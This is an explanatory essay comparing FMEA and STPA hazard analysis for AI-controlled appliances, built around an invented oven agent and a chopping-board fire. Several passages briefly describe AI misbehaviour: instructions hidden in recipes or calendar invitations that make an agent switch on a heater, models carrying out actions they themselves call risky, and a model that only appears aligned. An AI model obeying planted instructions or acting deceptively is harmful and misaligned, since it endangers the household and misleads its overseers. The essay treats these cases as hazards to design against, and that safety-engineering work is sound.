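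FMEA is tedious, but it is useful because somebody has to fill in every cell. It handles events like Eight Sleep's outage well. A team that had listed "connection drops" as a failure of a heated mattress would have had to fill in the effect as well, and "stays at the last temperature all night" is not hard to predict. The effect is easier to see in hindsight, but the failure involved one link and had one immediate consequence.

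### What the priority number hides

Teams usually give each of the three factors a score from 1 to 10. On the scales in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, a higher detection score means that people are less likely to notice the failure before it does harm. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

The relay's risk priority number is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Its severity score is 9 rather than 10 because an alarm warns anyone at home, while the lost "stop" command scores 10 because the kitchen is empty. The lost command scores only 2 for occurrence because home Wi-Fi drops often, but rarely just as a meal is about to burn.

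Going by these numbers, the team should address undercooked chicken first and the welded relay last. The lost command (10 × 2 × 5) and the worn door seal (5 × 4 × 5) tie at 100, although the first can burn the house down and the second hurts a hand. The scores are ranks, so multiplying them is misleading. A severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a 5, and the products have no clear meaning. Twelve of the thousand possible score combinations give exactly 100, including one with the lowest possible severity.

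Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure mode scored 10, 8 and 3 with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. Practitioners knew about this problem, and the older rules required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the total.

In 2019 the American and German car industries' associations, AIAG and VDA, went further and dropped the risk priority number from their joint handbook. AIAG (2019) calls the replacement Action Priority. A team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and least to detection, and reads off one of three priority levels. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that at high priority the team must find an action or improve its controls, and at medium priority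 it should. For the oven, this method correctly puts the lost command ahead of the door seal.

The new table still needs the same three scores, and occurrence is the hard one to score for a learned controller. A relay maker can test a thousand relays until they fail and report how many cycles they lasted. The agent's confusion of Fahrenheit and Celsius has no such wear-out rate. If the agent misreads a certain style of recipe, it may do so nearly every time, so an occurrence score of 4 would mostly reflect how often the family uses recipes from American websites.

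Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and similar hardware techniques do not suit AI systems. Hardware failures are random and have measured rates, whereas software failures are systematic, with causes that only a change to the design or something similar will remove. This argument is persuasive at least for the scores in the agent's row. It has little force against the rows for the relay and the seal, which wear out in the ordinary way whatever is giving the commands. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA as part of a wider analysis of the whole system, which seems the right use for it here.

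### A fire with no fault

The family has a small kitchen and keeps a plastic chopping board in the oven. At five o'clock one of them writes in the household chat, "Lasagne tonight, home by half past." The agent reads the message and preheats the oven to 200 °C. The board is polyethylene, which melts at about 130 °C, so it sags through the rack and drips onto the heating element. The element is far hotter than the air around it, and the plastic catches fire.

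Every part worked. The relay opened and closed on command. The firmware accepted 200 °C because its limit is 250 °C. The fuse stayed closed in air at about 200 °C, and cutting the power would not have put out burning plastic anyway. The camera software correctly found no food, which is normal when an oven is preheating. The agent's guess about dinner was also right. People also melt chopping boards by turning on an oven without looking inside, but they are usually in the kitchen to notice the smell.

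None of the five rows describes this fire, and more rows of the same kind would not help, because each row starts with a failure mode and no part failed here. The relay's row covers a relay that sticks, and the camera's row covers a camera that misjudges food. Nothing in the table prompts the team to consider what happens when the relay, camera and agent all work correctly while a piece of plastic lies on the rack.

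Analysts also consider each failure mode on the assumption that everything else performs as designed, as explained in *Limitations of FMEAs*, a guide from PTC, which sells FMEA software. In the relay's row, they therefore assume that the fuse works. If the fuse has an unnoticed defect, the welded relay heats the oven without limit, but this pair of faults is not in the table. The UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* warns that analysts may overlook important combinations for this reason. It adds that most accidents involve a significant human or outside influence, which FMEA does not usually include as a failure mode.

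There are too many combinations of failures to work through by hand. An oven with 200 failure modes has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. Even a complete list would leave out the chopping board fire, because it can happen without any part failing. To find it, the analyst would have to go through the ways in which working parts can meet ordinary circumstances, which are endless.

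### Adding rows for the agent

Defenders of FMEA can fairly reply that a functional FMEA can record this hazard. In a functional FMEA, the team lists what the product must do, instead of its parts, and asks how each function could go wrong. One of the oven's functions is to heat up when somebody wants it to. It could fail to heat, heat too much, heat for too long or heat when it shouldn't, and a thoughtful team considering the last of these may well think of things left inside. The team would then add a row with fire as the effect and a severity of 10. A sensible action would be to add an arming button like the heater's, and that safeguard would work.

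Whether the team finds the hazard depends on how it words the oven's function. If the specification reads "heats to the set temperature on command", the oven met it on the evening of the fire. The preheat counts as a failure only if somebody has added "provided that nothing inside can burn". Oven makers didn't need that condition before, because the person turning the knob was supposed to check. A team that adds the condition has already found the hazard and uses the FMEA table mainly to record it.

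In 2026, researchers published several lists of the ways AI agents fail, which might supply such conditions ready-made. The most relevant to the oven is the "AI-FMEA" in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). It lists twelve failure modes, from drifting data to poisoned memory, and gives typical causes, warning signs and controls for each, but no scores. Several would improve the oven's table. One covers instructions planted in what an agent reads, which is how the Tel Aviv boiler came on. Another covers tools that time out or change without notice, a more general version of the dropped Wi-Fi.

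The nearest match for the chopping board case is the row "unsafe actions". Its causes include vague operating rules, excess permissions and a mistaken target. The warning signs are an action outside the agent's scope, access to credentials such as passwords, and an attempt at a destructive command. The preheat would show none of these signs, because the family allowed the agent to start this oven. Of the row's controls, a request for confirmation might have prevented the fire if it had reminded someone to look inside the oven. Rollback, which means undoing an action, could not reverse a fire as it can a change to a database.

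Pan and colleagues recognise that harm can occur without a broken part. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, though no component seems to have failed in isolation. They therefore sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and networks and governance. This gives the analyst more places to look, but somebody still has to know how the household uses the product, for example that this family keeps a board in the oven.

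There is evidence that the connections between parts should have their own rows in the FMEA table. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examined 385 faults from 13,602 resolved problem reports and code changes in 40 widely used software projects, and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. It recommends more robust interfaces where a model's output becomes a command to ordinary software. In the oven, this is where "lasagne tonight" becomes a command to start heating to 200 °C. However, the study covered faults in software projects, and a fault that stops a program is easier to trace than a correct command sent at a bad time.

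Scoring the rows is harder still. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of a list of agent failures but says the ratings are illustrative, unvalidated judgements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example row in which the component is the training that aligns a model with its makers' aims, and the failure mode is a model that only appears to be aligned. It rates severity as "catastrophic" and occurrence as "low but non-zero". An engineer can do little with that occurrence rating, because it fits almost any rare event and no test would raise or lower it.

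Teams can get better evidence for the effect column by causing faults on purpose. *Alpha* (2026) did this with a simulated robot arm controlled by either a language model or a fixed script. The gripper slipped in the same trials under both controllers, so an ordinary hardware row would describe that failure well. When a fault shifted the arm's reach, the arm's final error grew steadily with the size of the fault under the script, but under the language model it was largest at the medium setting, at 32 cm, and fell to 27 cm at the strongest. A team that tested the language model with only the strongest fault would have understated the effect. The distances themselves mean little for a real kitchen, since they come from five trials at each setting in one simulator.

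FMEA can also be used after release. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used it to sort the problems that monitors found in an agent that audits company accounts, rating each by severity, probability and how widely its effects could spread. Over 220 runs, the system sent 243 findings to human reviewers and left 10,210 milder ones to automatic tracking. The system could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the agent's parts fitted together hid the difference. An oven maker could sort its logs in this way and learn something about near misses, but the damage from a fire can't be corrected the next day as a wrong figure in an audit can.

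*Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies the method earlier, to the process that produces the model. It divides that process into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback, and lists what can go wrong at each step, along with known remedies. For instance, the team may request too little data at the first step, and the remedy is to define the problem more clearly. This analysis would be well worth doing for the oven's camera, because it might lead someone to ask whether the training pictures include ovens with things stored in them. It is less useful for the agent, because an appliance maker will often rent its language model from another company and have no say in how that company trains it.

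Much of the other recent work on FMEA and language models is about the different task of using the models to write the analysis. For example, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four models to generate possible failure modes for software that plans radiotherapy. A model asked about ovens might well list "object left in oven", and producing such a list takes almost no effort. But there still seems to be no published FMEA of a language-model agent that operates a household appliance, so makers of such products have no worked example to copy.

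*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) updates the ML FMEA by adding a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before it fills in any rows. People who had used FMEA on learned systems thus found that they first needed a list of hazards from another source. The update also provides scoring criteria made for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous, and illustrates the additions with self-driving vehicles and a humanoid robot.

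For the oven, such a list could start with the agent's three commands (set the temperature, start and stop) and the circumstances in which each would be dangerous. "Start" is dangerous when something inside can burn, and an analyst can see that without assuming that any part has failed. STPA works this way, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents it as an attempt to fill gaps that FMEA leaves.

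## Analysing commands and feedback with STPA

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with accidents like the chopping-board fire in mind, where every part works. She treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nothing keeps the product within safe limits, which can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact in a way nobody had ruled out.

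The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives several examples. Sensors in the legs of the Mars Polar Lander signalled touchdown so that its software could shut off the engines. The sensors also sent a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. In another example, a car-rental firm in coastal Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while ferries were carrying them, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

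STPA describes such cases with a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a thermostat or a language model, sends commands to something and receives feedback from it. The controller has a control algorithm for choosing commands and a process model, which represents the thing it controls. A thermostat's process model is one number, the temperature at its sensor. The lander's process model incorrectly recorded that the lander was on the ground.

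The Handbook's procedure has four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and work out why they might happen.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything the people concerned are unwilling to lose, which can include privacy or a company's reputation. The analysis of the oven can start with harm alone, including illness from undercooked food.

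The team then lists the hazards. In STPA, each must describe the whole product and be a state that the designers never want to occur. "The relay has welded shut" fails because it describes a part and is only a possible cause. "The oven is hot" fails because an oven has to get hot. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten at most, and four will do here:

- **H-1:** The oven heats while something not meant for heating is inside.
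- **H-2:** The oven heats food hotter or longer than the food can stand without charring.
- **H-3:** A surface within a child's reach is hot enough to burn skin.
- **H-4:** The oven holds raw or half-cooked meat at a temperature at which bacteria multiply.

A hazard can be restated as a constraint that rules it out, such as "The oven must not heat while something not meant for heating is inside." Another kind of constraint specifies what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, such as "If something inside catches fire, the oven must cut the power and sound an alarm." Neither kind specifies how to meet the requirement, because choosing a solution this early tends to make analysts overlook better ones.

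H-1 already covers the chopping-board fire, although the team has not yet mentioned any components. Someone still has to think of H-1, and fire reports can help. In March 2023, a neighbour in Newton Abbot, England, heard smoke alarms in a house whose occupants were thought to be out, and firefighters found a wooden chopping board burning on the hob, according to Devon and Somerset Fire and Rescue Service's *Property fire* (2023). Bailiwick Express describes a similar fire in an empty flat in Jersey, where a plastic chopping board lay on a hob that someone had left on or "accidentally knocked on". Neither fire involved AI, but a team that had read a few dozen such reports would probably include H-1 in its list.

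### The control structure

The control structure is a diagram with the controllers stacked in order of authority. Commands run down it and feedback runs up. The same information for the oven fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands it can give | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Household member | Requests to the agent; the controls on the oven | The agent's replies and the app; in the kitchen, also sight and smell |
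| Language-model agent | Set temperature, start, stop | Oven temperature and target; "food" or "no food" from the camera software |
| Maker's cloud service | Relays the agent's commands; installs firmware updates | Whether the oven is online; error codes |
| Firmware | Opens or closes the relay | Air temperature inside the oven |

The heating element, which all of them control, is at the bottom. The agent also reads recipes and household messages, which the Handbook would draw as sideways arrows because they are neither commands to the agent nor feedback from the oven. An arrow means only that somebody can send the information, not that it arrives or that the receiver acts on it.

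According to Leveson and Thomas, drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that can give a command but lacks the feedback needed to determine when the command is safe. The oven has this flaw because the agent can start the heating but gets no feedback about objects other than food. A household member could see the chopping board, but only from the kitchen.

As the Handbook acknowledges, a control structure does not typically show how close things are to each other or how fire spreads, which is a serious gap for household products. No arrow in the diagram represents plastic dripping onto a heating element or laundry sagging against a heater. An STPA therefore covers the materials layer only through the hazards and circumstances that the team writes down, and someone has to find out from another source, such as the materials rows of an FMEA, how easily a chopping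 board melts.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen: the controller withholds the command, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or lets it run too long. The last applies only to commands that have a duration.

Suppose the oven's maker has adopted one of the proposals in the FMEA table, so that every start command now carries an end time. "Start heating" then has a duration and can go wrong in all four ways. (If start and stop were separate, momentary commands, the team would leave the last column blank and find the same problems under a "stop" that comes too early or too late.) The full row looks like this:

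| Command | Not given when needed | Given when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start heating | Agent does not start heating at the agreed time while raw chicken is waiting in the oven [H-4] | Agent starts heating while something not meant for heating is inside [H-1] | Agent gives "start" before "set temperature" while the old target is still 250 °C [H-2] | Agent ends heating while the chicken is still raw in the middle [H-4] |
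| | | Agent starts heating while a toddler is alone in the kitchen [H-3] | Agent starts heating hours after somebody put the chicken in [H-4] | Agent keeps heating after the lasagne is done [H-2] |

Each entry names the controller, the kind of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the real state of the oven and the room. An entry such as "Agent starts heating because it treats the oven as empty" would be a mistake, because it records one cause and discourages the team from looking for others.

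The team also ignores existing safeguards at this stage. It keeps an entry even if the product has a thermal fuse, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the fuse may fail or, as with the chopping board, may not suit the situation.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That is plausible for the types, but a team can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. It could fill in the column "given when unsafe" without thinking of a toddler, and a team that had only stored baking trays in an oven might write "tray" and conclude that metal is harmless. General wording such as "something not meant for heating" offers some protection. A single command can also need several entries. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which applied the four types to the development of advanced AI, found multiple unsafe actions for every command it examined.

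### Tracing the fire to its causes

In the last step, the team asks why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. The welded relay from the FMEA table is an example of the second problem, because it keeps the heating on after a correct "stop" command. For the chopping-board fire, the team starts from the entry marked H-1 and works backwards.

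The agent's process model may have been wrong because the agent took the camera software's correct report of "no food" to mean that the oven was empty. Or the oven may have been empty at the time of the report but not when the agent preheated it. The agent may also have had no feedback about chopping boards, since the oven has no sensor for them, and a better language model would then have made the same mistake. The control algorithm may have been at fault if the maker had told the agent to preheat the oven before meals without setting any conditions. Finally, somebody may have hidden an instruction to preheat in a recipe page, as the researchers in Tel Aviv hid one for the boiler in a calendar invitation.

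The Handbook warns against leaving these as a list of separate causes, because the list would miss how they combine and would be little more than an FMEA of single failures. The team should write out the sequence of events. At four o'clock the camera photographs an empty rack. At half past four, a child washes the chopping board and puts it in the oven. At five the agent reads "Lasagne tonight", finds no food in the latest report and starts heating. None of the earlier events is alarming, and heating the oven is dangerous only because the child has put the board in it.

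The team can now turn each cause into something to build and test. The figures are again only illustrations:

| Cause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes "no food" for "empty" | Camera software reports "empty", "occupied" or "cannot tell"; firmware refuses a remote start unless a report under 60 seconds old says "empty" | Put 100 household objects in the oven one at a time, with a clean lens and a greasy one, and send "start"; the element draws no current |
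| Nobody reports what goes in after the last picture | Opening the door blocks remote starts until somebody presses a button on the oven | Press the button, open the door, put a board in, close the door and send "start"; the element draws no current |
| Maker's instructions tell the agent to preheat before meals, without conditions | Agent may suggest preheating, but only a household member can approve it | Send 500 messages about dinner and approve nothing; the element draws no current |
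| Recipe or invitation contains a hidden instruction | Firmware applies the same conditions to every remote start, whatever text led to it | Plant instructions in recipes, messages and invitations, leave the button unpressed, and check the element |

All four tests measure the current in the heating element, so the tester does not need to know what happened inside the language model. The door requirement also needs a door switch. This oven lacks one, and adding it during design is much cheaper than adding it to an oven already in a kitchen. Someone could still press the button without looking inside, leaving the camera as the only protection.

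### What a learned controller breaks

Parts of this procedure assume a controller that engineers can inspect. In conventional firmware, they can find the variable that holds the temperature and check which line uses it, but a language model has no variable labelled "oven is empty". Asking the model is not a reliable substitute. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models controlling a robot often carry out actions that they correctly call risky when asked. A team that blames an unsafe command on a wrong process model is therefore inferring this from behaviour, and in some cases the process model may have been right and the choice of command wrong.

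The table of unsafe actions also needs a list of commands for its first column. The oven's agent has three, which is manageable. But a vision-language-action model produces many small movements a second, and whether "move the gripper one centimetre to the left" is safe depends on what the gripper holds and what it did a moment before. Nobody can list everything a household might ask a robot to do in ordinary language, either.

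The controller can also change after the analysis is finished. When the provider installs a new model, the explanations of why the agent might give a bad command are no longer valid, and the team has to examine them again. The hazards and unsafe actions stay valid because they describe the oven and the kitchen. Requirements placed in the firmware should also remain valid, which is an argument for putting them there. Researchers have proposed several ways around the other two problems.

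### Checking an agent's commands from outside

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the STPA steps to an agent whose commands are tool calls. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes finds that a user has booked a medical appointment at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker or tool failure, the agent moves the meeting, then reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to a colleague.

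The team first identifies the people affected and what they value, then defines a loss for each value. To prevent a loss of privacy, for example, the team requires that emails about a changed event leave out private details. It then rewrites the requirement as a rule that a program can check, such as "no information marked private reaches a person who was not invited". A separate program would intercept each tool call before it runs and, depending on the rules, block it, allow it, ask the user, or require a further call, such as an email to every guest after a change.

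Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems so that software can search them for violations. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but once the rules were added it found none up to the maximum length it examined. They have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

They chose a calendar agent because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise requirements. The oven's agent, which reads every message in the house, has that problem. But the oven accepts only three commands, so it is easy to write a rule for it such as "no start without a recent report that the oven is empty". The rule works only if the report is accurate, and a photograph of a dark rack is much harder to label correctly than a calendar entry.

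*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, a system that does part of the hazard analysis during use, for robots that take open-ended requests. Before the robot plans anything, a language model receives the request along with descriptions of the room, the user and the robot's abilities. It checks the task, the surroundings and the user's circumstances for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. It also lists any missing information.

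That list could be the most useful output for the oven. If the description of the room omits the inside of the oven, "contents unknown" would be a good reason to refuse to preheat. But a trained model does the analysis, and it can miss a hazard just as the agent can. SafeGate may supply contexts that the designers never thought of, but it cannot replace the requirements in the firmware.

### Splitting a learned controller into phases

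*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) covers controllers that produce movements. Its example is a simulated delivery drone whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The controller's network turns sensor readings directly into flight, so it has no separate parts for navigation and obstacle avoidance to diagram. The paper therefore divides the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The drone learns the whole mission at once, but testers examine each phase separately.

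For each phase, the team lists unsafe actions of the four types, treating "avoid the obstacle" as a single command. To find the causes, testers disturb the simulation in steps, for example by adding noise to the sensors, covering up to half the field of view, delaying the motors or raising the wind, and record where the controller begins to fail.

The published results cover obstacle avoidance, mostly in wind. The drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in 95% of attempts in wind of 4.5 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. With three trees close together, it succeeded in 90% of attempts without wind. The flight paths suggested that the drone usually steered too weakly or too strongly, and the team proposed retraining it in gradually stronger wind.

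In still air, the drone reached its target every time but sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres. A tester who counted only crashes would have missed this hazard.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions like those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems generous, since it failed one attempt in twenty at that speed. Even the perfect score in still air came from only 20 flights, and a drone that failed 13% of the time would have about a 6% chance of achieving the same score. They state that the method gives no guarantees, that it can miss rare cases and that a simulation may differ from the real world. They do not report whether the retraining helped.

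The approach would transfer fairly well to a humanoid that carries a hot pan. A team could test gripping, carrying and putting down separately, with steam on the camera or a pan heavier than expected. The approach suits the oven's agent less well, because testers can raise wind speed in steps but have no such scale for the wording of a message about dinner. A small change of phrase might alter the command more than a large one.

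### Measurable limits for a mobile robot

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) extends an STPA to quantitative results. Negri heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics and presented the analysis at MIT's annual STPA workshop in March 2026. The robot he analysed carries goods through a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, among people, and uses a trained neural network to recognise what is in front of it.

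The analysis lists nine unsafe actions, including a stop command that comes too late and a confident but wrong report from the network. Most of the causes it describes are wrong process models, and in several of them no part has failed. In one, staff wear yellow vests that were missing from the training data. In another, 15 people and eight other robots are in view at once, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds although each component is within its specification. In a third, the warehouse lighting changes and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without setting off an alarm. Negri presents these as scenarios from an analysis, not as incidents.

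The eight requirements that follow are specific enough to test whether the robot meets them. In 95% of cases, the robot must issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside its braking distance, and it must never take longer than 150 milliseconds. At full speed it travels 20 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, before the brakes have begun to act. If its inputs look unfamiliar or a sensor degrades, it must slow to half a metre per second within two seconds. The receiver of a safety command must acknowledge it within 10 milliseconds, or the sender repeats it up to three times.

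The stopping requirement measures time from when the robot detects a person, so it doesn't protect anyone the network fails to detect. A separate requirement addresses this by setting a minimum detection rate of 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios. A robot could miss the hazard in 1,000 scenarios and still meet that target. Whether this is acceptable depends on which hazards it misses, which the target doesn't take into account because it counts every scenario equally.

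To meet the requirements, Negri adds a supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation. The supervisor checks for unfamiliar inputs, slow responses and failing sensors, and can slow the robot in stages, whereas the original design could only carry on or stop. The targets are still proposals, because the framework is in development and the planned trials, first with 10 robots and then with 120, had not begun at the time of the talk.

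A mower or a home robot could use the same form of requirement, but the values would have to be worked out again. Negri can assume bright lighting, a structured layout and at most 40 robots in a zone, whereas a home robot may have to work with the lights off.

### An attacker as one more cause

Young and Leveson (2013) extended STPA to deliberate attacks in *Systems thinking for safety and security* and called the result STPA-Sec. It begins with the states that lead to losses, whereas security teams often begin with a list of threats. The analyst then looks for whatever in the design lets the product enter those states, whoever is responsible. The oven has only four hazards, so they make a shorter starting list than the home's many possible intruders.

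The extra work comes in the last step. For every cause already on the list, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could bring it about, for instance by forging, altering or blocking a command or its feedback. Someone could forge the oven's "empty" report or block a "stop", and the table already includes another example, the hidden recipe instruction. The same question applies to the maker's row in the control structure. An intruder who gained control of firmware updates could remove the 60-second rule, and the oven would then accept a remote start with anything inside.

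The approach suits products in which accidents and attacks can produce the same command. The oven's door switch and button stop a preheat whether the agent started it on a guess about dinner or a stranger planted the command. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) make the general point that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent.

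They also used a wargame about a group of drones under an AI agent to test how much the method catches. One team used STPA-Sec to plan the defence, while another used a version of it to plan attacks without full knowledge of the design. Both teams listed the same losses and most of the same hazards, which supports the view that hazards do not depend much on what is inside the controller. But the defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks, and 10 of the 21 succeeded at least in part. This was a single exercise, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a team can apply the procedure properly and still miss many of the ways someone could exploit a hazard it has listed.

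Another criticism of STPA-Sec, made in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, is that it neglects matters such as the confidentiality of data, which are important for security but not directly for safety. A team can partly correct this by adding the leak of sensitive information to its list of losses, as the Handbook allows. For household products, security and safety are hard to separate anyway. A team that listed only injuries might have ignored the floor plans on DJI's servers, yet a burglar could use a floor plan, together with a lock's record of when the family goes out, to decide which house to rob and when.

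## What each method finds and misses

The chopping-board fire is an invented case in which no part fails, so it favours STPA. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same system and count what each one finds. Few researchers have done this, and their results show a smaller difference between the methods than this example suggests.

### The same system, analysed twice

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper and found 22 hazards. Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results, and found 21.

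Merging the lists left 30 distinct hazards. By the paper's count, 13 are common to both methods, 9 are unique to STPA and 8 to FMEA. Its table of matches gives 11, 11 and 8, because two STPA hazards each correspond to two in the FMEA. On either count, a team that used only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

The two methods found much the same kinds of hazard. Software errors accounted for 72% of the hazards that only STPA produced and 62% of those that only FMEA produced, a small difference given that STPA's supporters expect it to do better on software. Faulty interaction between components accounted for 18% of the STPA-only hazards and none of the FMEA-only ones, but that 18% was only two hazards. The clearest difference was in the causes. STPA's fixed questions about each command led Sulaman to more detailed causes, such as messages that arrive late. Neither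 analyst found any human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

Because only one analyst used each method, it is impossible to tell whether differences in the results came from the methods or the analysts. Two engineers who both used FMEA might also have produced lists that only partly overlapped. Earlier comparisons were more favorable to STPA. In one, analysts used STPA to study a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude where radar separation rules would prevent it, and they found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who compared STPA with older methods had often helped develop STPA. This is a reason to give more weight to outsiders' results, though it does not make the 19 requirements wrong.

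Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, studied a machine-learning service that turns written prompts into pictures. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied both FMEA and STPA to each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the product. For the training data, they found 22 failure modes with FMEA and 22 unsafe control actions with STPA. For the model combined with its filters, they found 14 and 16.

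Both analyses of the training data found a fault that the researchers had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English ones, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only the STPA included a fault between teams, in which the people who set the filtering requirements send them too late for the product team to use. An oven maker could have the same problem with the company that supplies its language model. If the supplier announces a new version the day before switching to it, the maker has no time to repeat its tests. An FMEA of the oven's parts would not list this late notice as a fault.

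One researcher led all six analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the next. The paper also describes them as illustrations, not complete analyses. Like the car study, it mainly shows that the two methods produce lists of similar length with some different items.

### Robots that touch people

Robot researchers have often compared or combined STPA with relatives of FMEA, usually HAZOP, rather than FMEA itself. In HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each thing the design is supposed to do. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023), for example, compares STPA with HAZOP, which engineers had already used successfully on mining machinery.

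A robot that supports patients during breast X-rays is closer to a household product, because it holds an untrained person. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analysed a two-armed prototype for people who lack the upper-body strength to stay in position. Staff cannot hold these patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers divided the procedure into eight steps and examined each with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems in which analysts check whether an action could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They applied STPA only to what the radiographer and the patient do. For example, the radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or the patient might move before the arms have returned to rest.

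The analyses tightened all 19 of the robot's original requirements and added eight more. Stefanakos and colleagues credit 13 of the 27 to SHARD alone, 7 to STPA alone and 7 to both. These counts don't rank the methods, since nobody applied STPA to the robot's own commands. The study shows a practical way to divide the work, using SHARD for the robot and STPA for the people around it. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or a misread display, not from broken parts. The analysis covers a planned procedure, and the researchers have yet to test whether the requirements make patients safer.

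### Would either method have caught the real incidents?

The Eight Sleep outage and the Yarbo emergency stop provide a rough test of the methods. The table shows the entry that would have exposed each problem and what the team would have needed to know to write it. The Yarbo entries assume that Makris is right about the remote release.

| Incident | FMEA row | Unsafe control action | Knowledge needed |
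|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Sleep bed stays hot | Server link carries temperature commands. Failure mode: no contact for hours. Effect: heater keeps its last setting | Bed's controller keeps heating at 43 °C all night after losing contact, with skin against the surface | A permitted temperature can burn if contact lasts long enough |
| Yarbo stop released remotely | Emergency stop keeps the motors off until someone resets it at the machine. Failure mode: a remote command releases it. Effect: robot can drive into the person who pressed it | Remote operator gives "release stop" while someone is within reach of the robot | The maker's remote access can send this command |

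For the bed, FMEA does about as well as STPA. The weak point of the FMEA row is the severity score. A team that thinks only of comfort might score severity at 3, occurrence at 4 and detection at 2, which gives a priority number of 24. If someone on the team knows about slow burns, the team might raise severity to 8, which brings the priority number to 64. STPA has the same weakness one step earlier, because the team will find the unsafe action only if it has already listed burns from prolonged contact as a hazard. Eight Sleep would have learned little from an entry about the server, because customers had already asked for offline control.

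STPA has an advantage over FMEA with the emergency stop. An FMEA team would normally ask whether the button's contacts could stick or a wire could break. If the team had defined the function as "stops the robot when pressed", a remote release would not count as a failure. The row in the table covers remote release only because its function includes a reset at the machine. An STPA team with "release stop" on its list of commands would see the danger at once. But a team that drew only the button and the owner's app would miss that command, because it would have left out the staff's diagnostic connection, which carries it.

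Each of the four entries took a few minutes to write because the outcome was known. A real team would have had to pick them out of perhaps several hundred others. A Yarbo engineer could also have written the right row and ranked it last. For example, one row in Beer's FMEA of the car describes an attacker posing as a measuring device. It has the highest possible severity, but its priority number is 15 out of 125, the lowest of the 21 rows, because Beer rated such an attack as very unlikely.

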